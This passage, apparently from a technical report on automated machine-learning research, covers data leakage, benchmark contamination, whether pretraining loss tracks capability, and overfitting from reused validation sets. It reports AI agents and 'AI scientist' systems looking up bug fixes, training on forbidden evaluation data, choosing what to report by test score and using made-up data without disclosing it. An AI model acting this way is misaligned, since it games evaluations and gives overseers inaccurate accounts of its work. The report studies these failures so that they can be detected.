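- The test data aren't properly separate. A study may have no test set, or the same record may appear in both portions. Researchers may also fill in missing values, or choose input variables, using the training and test data together.
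- The model uses information it shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure.
- The test data don't match the claim. They may come from an earlier period than the training data, from the same patients, or from an unrepresentative sample.

Kapoor and Narayanan's detailed example is civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values before setting aside the test data. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared.

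When agents are tested, the answer often leaks through their working environment. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) asks agents to find the cause of real bugs from the history of distributed systems. In early experiments, the agents' workspace contained the project's later history, including the fixes, and the folder names revealed the number of the original bug report. *DistDebug-Bench* reports that 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4 (28.3%) retrieved or tried to retrieve the answer this way. After the benchmark's developers removed the later history, the count fell to 4. The score from such an attempt is wrong whether the agent is cheating or just being thorough.

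In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), some coding agents broke the data rules by training on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, or by computing input features from the batch of data they were about to score. Their runs took the top places. The final scores came from data that no run had seen, so the agents hadn't memorised the answers, but the ranking still compared agents that had used forbidden data with agents that hadn't.

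Two "AI scientist" systems, which run a project from idea to finished paper, did better on outright leakage in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). The researchers gave both systems an invented classification task. To check whether the systems peeked at the test labels, they flipped 20% or 30% of those labels at random. With 20% flipped, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly scores 80%, so a higher score means that the labels leaked. Neither system peeked, but both chose which experiments to report partly by test score, and both sometimes used a subset of the data, or data they had made up, without mentioning it in the paper.

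### Contaminated benchmarks

To measure contamination, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write over a thousand new school mathematics problems in 2024, matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K. The difference between a model's scores on GSM8K and on the new set, GSM1k, estimates how much of its GSM8K score came from familiarity with the test. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both sets. Models that assigned a high probability to the text of the GSM8K questions tended to drop further.

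By 2026 the concern had moved to programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each, a model changes the code to fix a reported problem, and automated tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. According to the blog Useful Machines, 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description, and some of the tests rejected correct solutions.

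That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Broken tasks would then account for most of the gap between that score and 100%.

OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests demanded the exact class names from the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions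 from the projects' histories.

Broken tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but these effects don't cancel out. If a test requires an arbitrary class name, skill won't help a model guess it, but a model that has seen the original fix can reproduce the name, so the benchmark measures only memory on such tasks. As models improve and solve the sound tasks, the differences between their scores depend increasingly on the broken ones.

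### Random rewards that raised the score

In 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more, according to the review in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Anyone who had tried a new reward scheme on this model and gained 21 points would naturally have credited the scheme, even though random rewards produced about the same gain.

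The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest, and two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

- Clipping. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. On this account, the limit acts unevenly, so random rewards end up strengthening what the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in a code-like style, which suited the problems.
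- Contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model of similar size managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Model strength. The effect of clipping may be too small to matter, and stronger models outside the Qwen family also gained.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends its experiments against the charge of contamination by noting that none of its training datasets appear among Qwen's listed sources. This makes contamination less likely, but doesn't show that the model hadn't seen the test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them with random rewards. The strings appeared either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. Outcomes differed sharply between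 the two conditions, as they also did for a Qwen and a Llama model. Since there was no real problem to remember, a prompt can apparently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

Contamination explains well why the gain was large on an old benchmark and small on a new contest, but it can't be the whole explanation if clean inputs have a similar effect. The dispute is still open. An automated researcher should add a control run with random rewards, which would have exposed the problem whatever its cause.

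### Which checks an agent can run alone

| Check | Sign of trouble | What it misses | Can an agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit one small batch | The loss doesn't fall close to zero | Any bug that still lets the model memorise | Yes |
| Shuffle all the labels before starting | The test score is better than chance | Duplicate records, contamination | Yes, if it can rerun the whole procedure |
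| Use a fresh test set | The score drops on new questions | Faults that affect both sets | Only if a program can produce sound new questions |
| Look for a canary string | The model can complete a random string that the benchmark's creators put in their files | Copies of the questions without the string | Yes, if the creators included one |
| Compare with a trusted reference | Results differ by more than rounding explains | Mistakes that the reference shares | Yes, if a reference exists |

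Shuffling the labels can reveal leakage because random labels contain nothing to learn. If a ten-class model trained on them scores 15% on the test set instead of 10%, and the difference is too large to be chance, the procedure must be leaking information about the test labels. This can happen when a script selects input variables using all the data, including the test set.

Checking that a model can fit one batch is probably the most common advice to beginners, but it misses many bugs. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models not used to develop the tool. Fitting one batch detected 22% of the bugs, because many of them, such as letting one example's data affect another's prediction, don't stop the loss from falling. A set of 18 quick checks detected 78% and raised a false alarm on 6% of the healthy models. One of these checks, which found a real bug in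 a published image model, replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the predictions for the others change.

An agent could run all 18 checks in seconds before every experiment. But the 78% applies to planted bugs of kinds the tool was built to catch. Only three of 28 reproduced bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow were of kinds the tool could detect, as were three of the 18 real errors that TrainCheck's developers released. Most of the others were in areas such as data handling and distributed training, which a test of one model on one batch doesn't cover.

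A second agent can also audit the first. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes scientists using audit agents to prevent test-set leakage and detect forbidden downloads. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faulty methods in AI-written research, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even the higher accuracy is too low for an auditor to certify results without help.

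At Amazon, an agent chooses which checks to run and searches for the cause of each failure, but it can't change the rules for passing. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. The checks also need a reference that doesn't come from the code under test. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no independent implementation existed yet, so Wen and colleagues could neither pass nor fail its layers. An agent that invents a new layer never has an independent implementation to check it against. It can write a second, simpler version to compare with the first, but if it has misunderstood its own idea, both versions may contain the same mistake.

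## When pretraining loss and capability come apart

Pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts text, even when the result isn't due to luck, bugs or leakage. Developers want a model that answers questions, writes programs and learns well from further training. Loss is the easiest signal to obtain, and autoresearch optimises only loss, so much of the fourth premise depends on whether a lower loss means a more capable model.

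### The case for trusting the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested copies of these three saved during training on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against the pretraining loss. The points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so models with equal loss scored about equally well whatever their size. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every drop in loss brought a higher score. The weakest correlation was −0.804, on MMLU.

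All these models had the same architecture, while a research agent may change the architecture. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied that too, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared a model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and found that the two follow

L_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that data can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. In the experiments, changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings did not move the curve. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, moved it only slightly, while changing the training data moved it a lot. The table shows models with about 420 million weights after training on roughly 8 billion tokens,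 with losses in nats per token.

| Training data | Model | Average loss on five validation sets | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (web, books, code and papers) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

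The first and third rows tie on validation loss but differ by 0.74 nats on the answers. Most of this difference comes from one benchmark, MMLU, where the two Llama losses are 2.24 and 5.33. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, the C4 model did slightly better. The Pile models have the best validation loss but do much worse on the answers than the FineWeb-Edu models. So no single relationship between loss and skill holds across datasets, and it is not surprising that nanochat's change of data improved the loss but slightly lowered the CORE score.

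### How often the relationship fails

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance followed a smooth, predictable curve as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The 39% counts only predictable improvement, so it leaves out the tasks where performance stays flat and then jumps, even though models with lower loss do eventually get better at them.

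The choice of validation text can also change which model looks better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large dataset. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code. Even with the same benchmark and training data, two studies that set up the test differently got different curves. BoolQ, for example, showed no trend in *DataDecide* because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses.

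A model can get worse at a skill while its average loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks a 160-million-parameter model on a task that requires choosing between two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to …". Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, while accuracy on the task dropped below chance and then recovered. This would happen if the model learned to repeat names before it learned which one to leave out. A search that stopped training during the drop would end with a model that had a lower loss but was worse at the task than before.

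### Ten tokens in a row

Some of the jumps follow from arithmetic. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model gets ten tokens right in a row, and it gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of success is p¹⁰, or in terms of the average loss L on those tokens,

success = e^(−10L)

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
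| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |

The step from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.18 nats, more than the step from 0.8 to 0.9, which lowers it by 0.12. But on a test of 100 questions, the first step would most likely leave the score at zero, and the second would add about 24 correct answers. Someone watching only the score would think the model had made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly.

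Jumps like this are at the centre of a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from small models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps come from the metrics researchers choose, since an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden.

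Du and colleagues tested this reply. On four of their 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and the GSM8K math problems, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. They then rescored MMLU and a Chinese exam using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can improve gradually. The scores still stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

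A second continuous metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Du and colleagues don't count this as progress on the task. The score can improve even when a model knows none of the answers. With four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

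Schaeffer's explanation is convincing for long exact answers but less so for MMLU, where the model makes a single choice. Still, the small models in *DataDecide* gave useful signals on MMLU once Magnusson and colleagues scored the probability of the right answer. The format may explain the difference, because a model may know something about a subject before it has learned to choose among lettered options. Lourie and colleagues argue that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but that other jumps have proved "stubbornly emergent".

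If a finer metric can show early progress, an automated research agent can work on the skill with five-minute runs. Otherwise, it has to train every candidate past the threshold to find out whether the skill improved. The agent can't work out how much training that takes from the figure of 2.2, because loss per token depends on the text and the tokenizer.

### A few tokens among many

Average loss gives every token the same weight, but a skill may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a calculation, and a change in the recipe lowers the loss on those tokens from 2 nats to 1. The probability the model gives to the right result rises from 14% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.001 nats, or about 0.0003 BPB with the tokenizer in the report's first example. That is a small fraction of the seed-to-seed variation assumed earlier. A keep-or-discard loop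 would rank this change below one that lowered the loss on all the other tokens by 0.005 nats and taught the model no arithmetic.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried weighting the tokens when computing the loss. A language model with an added scoring layer assigns a weight to each token in 550 examples. A program then fits a curve from the weighted loss to known benchmark scores, adjusts the weights to improve the fit, and repeats both steps. The researchers used more than 50 open models, fitting on smaller ones and testing on larger ones, and report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points.

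The examples come from the same six benchmarks that the method predicts, and the weights come from models' scores on them. The weighted loss is therefore a good proxy for those benchmarks, but there is no particular reason to expect it to measure skills they leave out.

### After fine-tuning

Du and colleagues and Mayilvahanan and colleagues both tested models straight after pretraining. Developers then train the model further, and some models respond better to this than others with the same loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that even after the loss had almost stopped falling, longer pretraining helped models transfer to new tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with the same loss, which seems to contradict Du's single curve. But the differences were largest when the loss was close to its minimum, and Du's models were still improving.

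Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, according to the summary in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026).

Two ordinary settings can lower the loss but harm the fine-tuned model. One is learning-rate decay, in which the learning rate is reduced towards the end of pretraining, as is usual. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the rate constant. For a model of 8 billion weights, this raised the loss by 0.127 nats compared with the best decaying schedule, more than eight times the gain that the researcher in the first section kept. But after fine-tuning, the model's average score on three benchmarks was 1.1 points higher than with any of the decaying schedules. At 1 billion weights the advantage was only 0.3 points, which could be luck. When they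 added an intermediate training stage, the advantage was 0.8 points at the smaller size and again 1.1 at the larger.

Their explanation uses the valley picture from the discussion of loss spikes. A decaying learning rate lets the weights settle into a narrow, steep-sided valley. Fine-tuning then moves the weights, and in a steep valley even a small move raises the loss a lot. A constant rate leaves the weights in a flatter region, where they can move further before the model loses what it learned.

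The other setting is weight decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight model on 140 tokens per weight with three strengths of decay. The standard value, 0.1, gave a loss of 2.609, while 0.3 gave 2.621 and 1.0 gave 2.706. After fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the standard one, and the model trained with 0.3 did best.

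Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that weight decay made no difference, but they tried only 0.033 and 0.1 and did no fine-tuning. Han's results also support loss in one case. For their largest model, with 4 billion weights, the weight decay that gave the lowest loss also gave the best fine-tuned model. They add that for very large models trained on far more text, a much lower loss may matter more than easier adaptation.

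The gap between pretraining loss and capability can be wider outside ordinary language. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models to fill in missing symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict properties such as activity against HIV. As one small model trained for longer, its loss kept falling, but its scores after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When the researchers froze the model and fitted only a simple predictor on top, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of 36 tasks. The curvature of the loss didn't predict the results either, so the valley explanation may not hold for these models.

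### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only after the model has produced one. In the ten-token task, with 16 attempts at each problem, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 solves about 1.5% of problems at least once, and a model with 0.6 solves about 9%. The two models looked equally poor on the earlier test, but the second can learn from about six times as many problems.

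*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues mathematically that later training depends more on coverage, the probability that a pretrained model places on good responses, than on a low average loss. It also shows that learning to predict the next token tends to improve coverage, which helps explain why loss is so often a useful guide to capability.

The strongest evidence that pretraining loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) pretrained models of up to a billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Lower pretraining loss predicted better results on the first attempt, and the strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with the most. Checkpoints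 of a billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. In both cases, the models compared had trained on the same kind of data, as Du's had.

Scores after fine-tuning, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, can be less reliable predictors of final performance than pretraining loss. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores after fine-tuning were sometimes weaker after identical reinforcement learning. Two better predictors were the loss on held-out problems and pass@k for large k, where pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise finds that a base model's pass@k generally rises with its pass@k after reinforcement learning.

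Qu also shows that a model can have all the parts of a skill and still fail to improve through reinforcement learning. In experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could reliably carry out every step of a task but never produced a complete solution during training, so there was nothing to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for the models to start improving.

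### What developers measure instead

Many developers measure loss on reference answers, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. One of their Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth curve.

A lower loss on the answers doesn't always bring a higher score, so some developers use two-step prediction. They first use small models to predict the large model's loss on a task's answers, and then convert that loss to accuracy with a second fitted curve. Lourie and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that have used task losses in this way. A common choice for the second step is an S-shaped curve:

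accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets the steepness. With four answer options, k = 5 and L₀ = 1, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 1.8 raises accuracy from 25.2% to 26.3%, while lowering it from 1.4 to 1.0 raises accuracy from 34% to 62.5%. If every small model is on the flat part of the curve, noise in the scores hides the slope and the program can't estimate where the rise begins. Developers therefore need some models that have already started to improve on the task, or results from older models on the same benchmark.

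The most direct alternative to pretraining loss is to test the model on tasks. A small suite such as CORE covers skills that a model has before fine-tuning, and pass@k indicates whether the model already produces some correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Measuring how well a model adapts takes more compute, because developers have to fine-tune it first. Yano and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model at a range of learning rates, because a single rate might have favoured one of them.

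### When loss alone is enough

Pretraining loss is a reliable guide for comparing models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, if the validation text resembles the text the models will be used on and they won't be trained further. It is also useful for comparing models before reinforcement learning if they differ mainly in size or in how long they were trained. It is a poor guide for choosing training data or for judging whether a model has acquired a particular skill.

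Autoresearch meets the most important of these conditions, because its agent can't change the data or the tokenizer. That probably helped the agent's improvements carry over to CORE. But the agent can change the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay. In Han and colleagues' experiment, increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the loss by 0.012 nats, or about 0.004 BPB with the earlier tokenizer. A keep-or-discard loop would have rejected that setting, even though it produced the best fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning a few rejected candidates along with the winner would reveal such cases, but it would require extra runs and a second metric.

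## Reusing the same held-out data many times

A loop that judges hundreds of changes measures them all on the same validation set. Rerunning the winner with new seeds averages out the luck behind the winner's curse described earlier, but every rerun still gets its score from the same examples. If a change happens to suit those examples, it will suit them every time. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call the resulting error adaptive overfitting and measure it as

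gap = (loss on unlimited new data) − (loss on the reused data)

Each choice a researcher or agent makes after seeing a score carries a little information about the validation examples into the next model. This happens even when nobody cheats, so it is the mildest test of premise 5, that the score stays reliable when a system optimises against it.

### A fixed list and a list that reacts to scores

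Suppose a researcher writes down k models before she sees any scores, and then measures the error rate of each on n examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard result for this case. The chance that any of the k measurements is off by more than ε is at most

2k e^(−2ε²n)

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 2.8 for 50 models and 4.2 for a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of models.

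This result no longer applies once she picks a model after seeing earlier scores, because the model then depends on the examples used to test it. Suppose she scores 500 lists of random answers on a yes-or-no task with 5,000 validation examples. The best list scores about 52% by luck. If she then flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50% and lets all 500 lists vote on each example, the vote scores about 60% on the validation set and 50% on any other data. Each score reveals very little about the hidden answers, but the vote combines the information from all 500. Agents in the weak-to-strong study exploited unlimited scoring in a similar way.

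Four times as many lists would roughly double the inflation. This matches Blum and Hardt's result that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

### Counting what a search could have learned

The logarithm offers a way out. Suppose that everything a search takes from the validation data fits into one of M possible messages, fixed in advance. The search could then have ended in at most M different models, and the researcher can treat those as her fixed list, even though she trains only a few of them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the resulting description-length bound. With probability 1 − δ, the error of the measurement is at most

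√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

They apply it to an agent that learns only whether each new model beat the best so far, which is one bit per query. The agent can make up to 50 queries and must stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, which gives about 14 million possible histories. The table shows the results for 5,000 examples, with the 5% risk of failure split evenly over the seven improvements.

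| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

If the agent saw the exact accuracy after each query, each answer could take 5,001 values instead of two. The same formula would then give a margin of about 21 points after 50 queries, which is too wide to be useful. The agent might overfit by less than that, but this argument couldn't guarantee it.

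The cap on improvements matters as much as the single bit. Without the cap, an agent could change one prediction at a time, keep each change that improved the score, and get every answer right after 5,000 queries.

### Scoring systems that reveal less

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a set step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a step of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive. With k submissions and n held-out examples, the worst-case error grows as (log(k)/n)^(1/3) instead of with √k. This guarantee covers only the best score so far, so it is consistent with a proof that no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen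 models.

The Ladder still publishes scores occasionally. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses these scores to overfit severely when the sample is small, and proposes publishing a randomly resampled estimate instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) also adds randomness, and reduces the error from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, a program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. It stops answering once it reaches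 a limit on the number of these noisy answers. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. A network that memorises its training examples would reach the limit quickly, because its training and held-out figures nearly always differ.

### People overfit less than the theory allows

Machine learning researchers mostly ignored these precautions and reused the same test sets for years. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but each point of progress on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy,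 because their designers had seen the most scores, but they lost the least. The researchers attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in 120 Kaggle competitions by comparing entrants' public scores with their final ones. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two agreed closely across all submissions. In the exception, the organisers hadn't split the data at random. Two more competitions showed larger gaps among the top tenth of submissions. One had only 90 public test examples, and the other had about 4,000 that came from seven people. Elsewhere the gap was typically under one percentage point. In several of the largest competitions, gaps were still more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Kaggle also limits how often people may submit,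 whereas an agent can request a score every five minutes overnight.

The small gaps have several possible explanations. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct ones. Tasks with many classes are harder to overfit through scores. Bertran and colleagues favour a third explanation, that successful strategies can be described briefly, by an architecture, an optimiser, a schedule and a few settings. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

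### Strategies in 32 tokens

Researchers can test this explanation with agents, because a new agent has no memory of an earlier agent's experiments. Bertran and colleagues had one Claude Opus agent, the explorer, use validation scores to improve a model. A second agent read the explorer's records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. The eight datasets covered census incomes, synthetic gene data, film-review sentiment, two image classification tasks, image generation, human preferences between chatbot replies, and language modelling.

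The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on further data that no agent saw. Reproducers given 32-token summaries came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 improvements. The three failures were on the image classification tasks. Reproducers given an empty summary only matched the explorer's first model, so the summaries carried information. One language-modelling strategy had about 30 non-default choices and could still be reproduced from a 16-token summary. At eight tokens, the summary left out the batch size and two architectural details, and performance fell sharply.

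This is good evidence against large-scale overfitting, but weaker evidence about small gains. For a model near 1 BPB, 5% is 0.05 BPB, about twice the gain Karpathy's agents made in a whole session. The formal guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token message and 5,000 examples is about 20 points. It also covers the reproducer's model rather than the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues point out that real summaries come from a much smaller set of likely messages, but nobody has worked out how to count them.

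Their other experiment gave explorers only the one bit described above. On all eight datasets, these explorers matched or slightly outperformed those that saw full scores. Apparently, most of the useful choices were between options different enough that "better" or "not better" sufficed. Here the bound does cover the explorer's own models. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9. One-bit feedback therefore provides a guarantee with no visible loss in performance, as long as someone fixes the number of queries and improvements beforehand. Autoresearch does not meet these conditions, because its agent reads the exact BPB and runs until a person stops it.

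Both experiments rely on the assumption that the agent learned nothing about the validation examples during training. Bertran and colleagues think the results are hard to reconcile with memorised data, but say that only newly collected datasets could settle the question.

### What happens with access to the examples

To test whether the method could detect overfitting, the researchers then tried to cause it. They told agents that maximising the validation score was their only goal, and let them open the validation data. For five of the eight tasks they also shrank the validation set, and for two of these they corrupted some labels. The CIFAR-10 validation set went from 5,000 images to 200, with 10% of the labels wrong.

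At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. On every task, agents found the obvious way to overfit, which was to train on the validation examples. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell short at all 38 of these improvements, but at only 6 of the other 64. Comparing an agent's result with a reproducer's is therefore a promising way to detect gross overfitting, although this deliberately easy test is the only one so far.

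Training on the validation set is closer to data leakage than to adaptive overfitting, because the information comes from the examples themselves and not from a series of scores. The 38 cases therefore show what agents do when they have access to the data, but are little evidence of what agents could extract from scores alone if they tried as hard.

### When there is little data behind the score

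*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failed search for a way to estimate a model's performance on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on only 32. A coding agent had the results of six models and could change both how to pick the 32 tasks and how to turn their scores into an estimate. The evaluation fitted each method to five models and measured its error on the sixth, rotating through all six. Over 34 methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never had, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

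The results of two other projects fall between this failure and those on the eight datasets. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran loops of 200 rounds. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest types. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) used an autoresearch-style loop to search for ways to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The search scored each method on 65 past dates, and Shin collected the later data only after the search ended. The table gives accuracy gains for the first search, reductions in forecast error relative to a simple average for the next three, and reductions in estimation error for the last.

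| Search | Data behind each score | Attempts | Gain on reused data | Gain on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types, best of eight changes | 2,000 examples | 200 rounds | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Growth forecasts, run 1 | 65 dates | 232 | 14% | 5.5% |
| Growth forecasts, run 2 | 65 dates | 228 | 49% | 19% |
| Growth forecasts, run 3 | 65 dates | 201 | 19% | −9% |
| Choosing 32 tasks | 6 models | 34 | 2.42 points | −0.10 points |

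The amount of data explains much of this pattern, but the number of attempts doesn't, since the search that failed completely made the fewest. For the task-selection search, the relevant sample is the six models, not the 107 tasks, because the goal was to predict a new model's score. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to pick 32 of the 107 tasks, so many selections will fit six models by coincidence.

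The searches also differ in what the candidates learn from. An image classifier learns from 50,000 training images, and the validation score is only used to choose between training recipes. In the task-selection search, the same six models provided both the training and the validation data, so there was no larger source of evidence to keep a method from overfitting to them. Nobody tried to fit the winning method into 32 tokens, so it is unknown whether it would have fit.

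These comparisons are rough. One withheld model shows only that a near-perfect validation score brought no visible benefit, not that the methods got worse. Shin's later data cover 36 quarters, including the pandemic, so some of the lost gains may reflect a changed economy.

In the forest experiment, reuse harmed the record of what worked more than it harmed the final program. About 19% of the changes that the simplest loop kept gave no improvement on 50,000 unseen examples. Sun and colleagues compared this loop with a rule under which the proposer learns only which change won, if any, and the evidence required to keep a change increases with the number of possible histories. That rule kept about 3 changes per run instead of 13, none of them false, and reached the same final accuracy. A conventional correction that ignores adaptive choice also kept no false changes, though with 2,000 examples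 it gained only 2.35 points. Most of the false changes may therefore have come from picking the best of many noisy scores rather than from adaptation to the examples.

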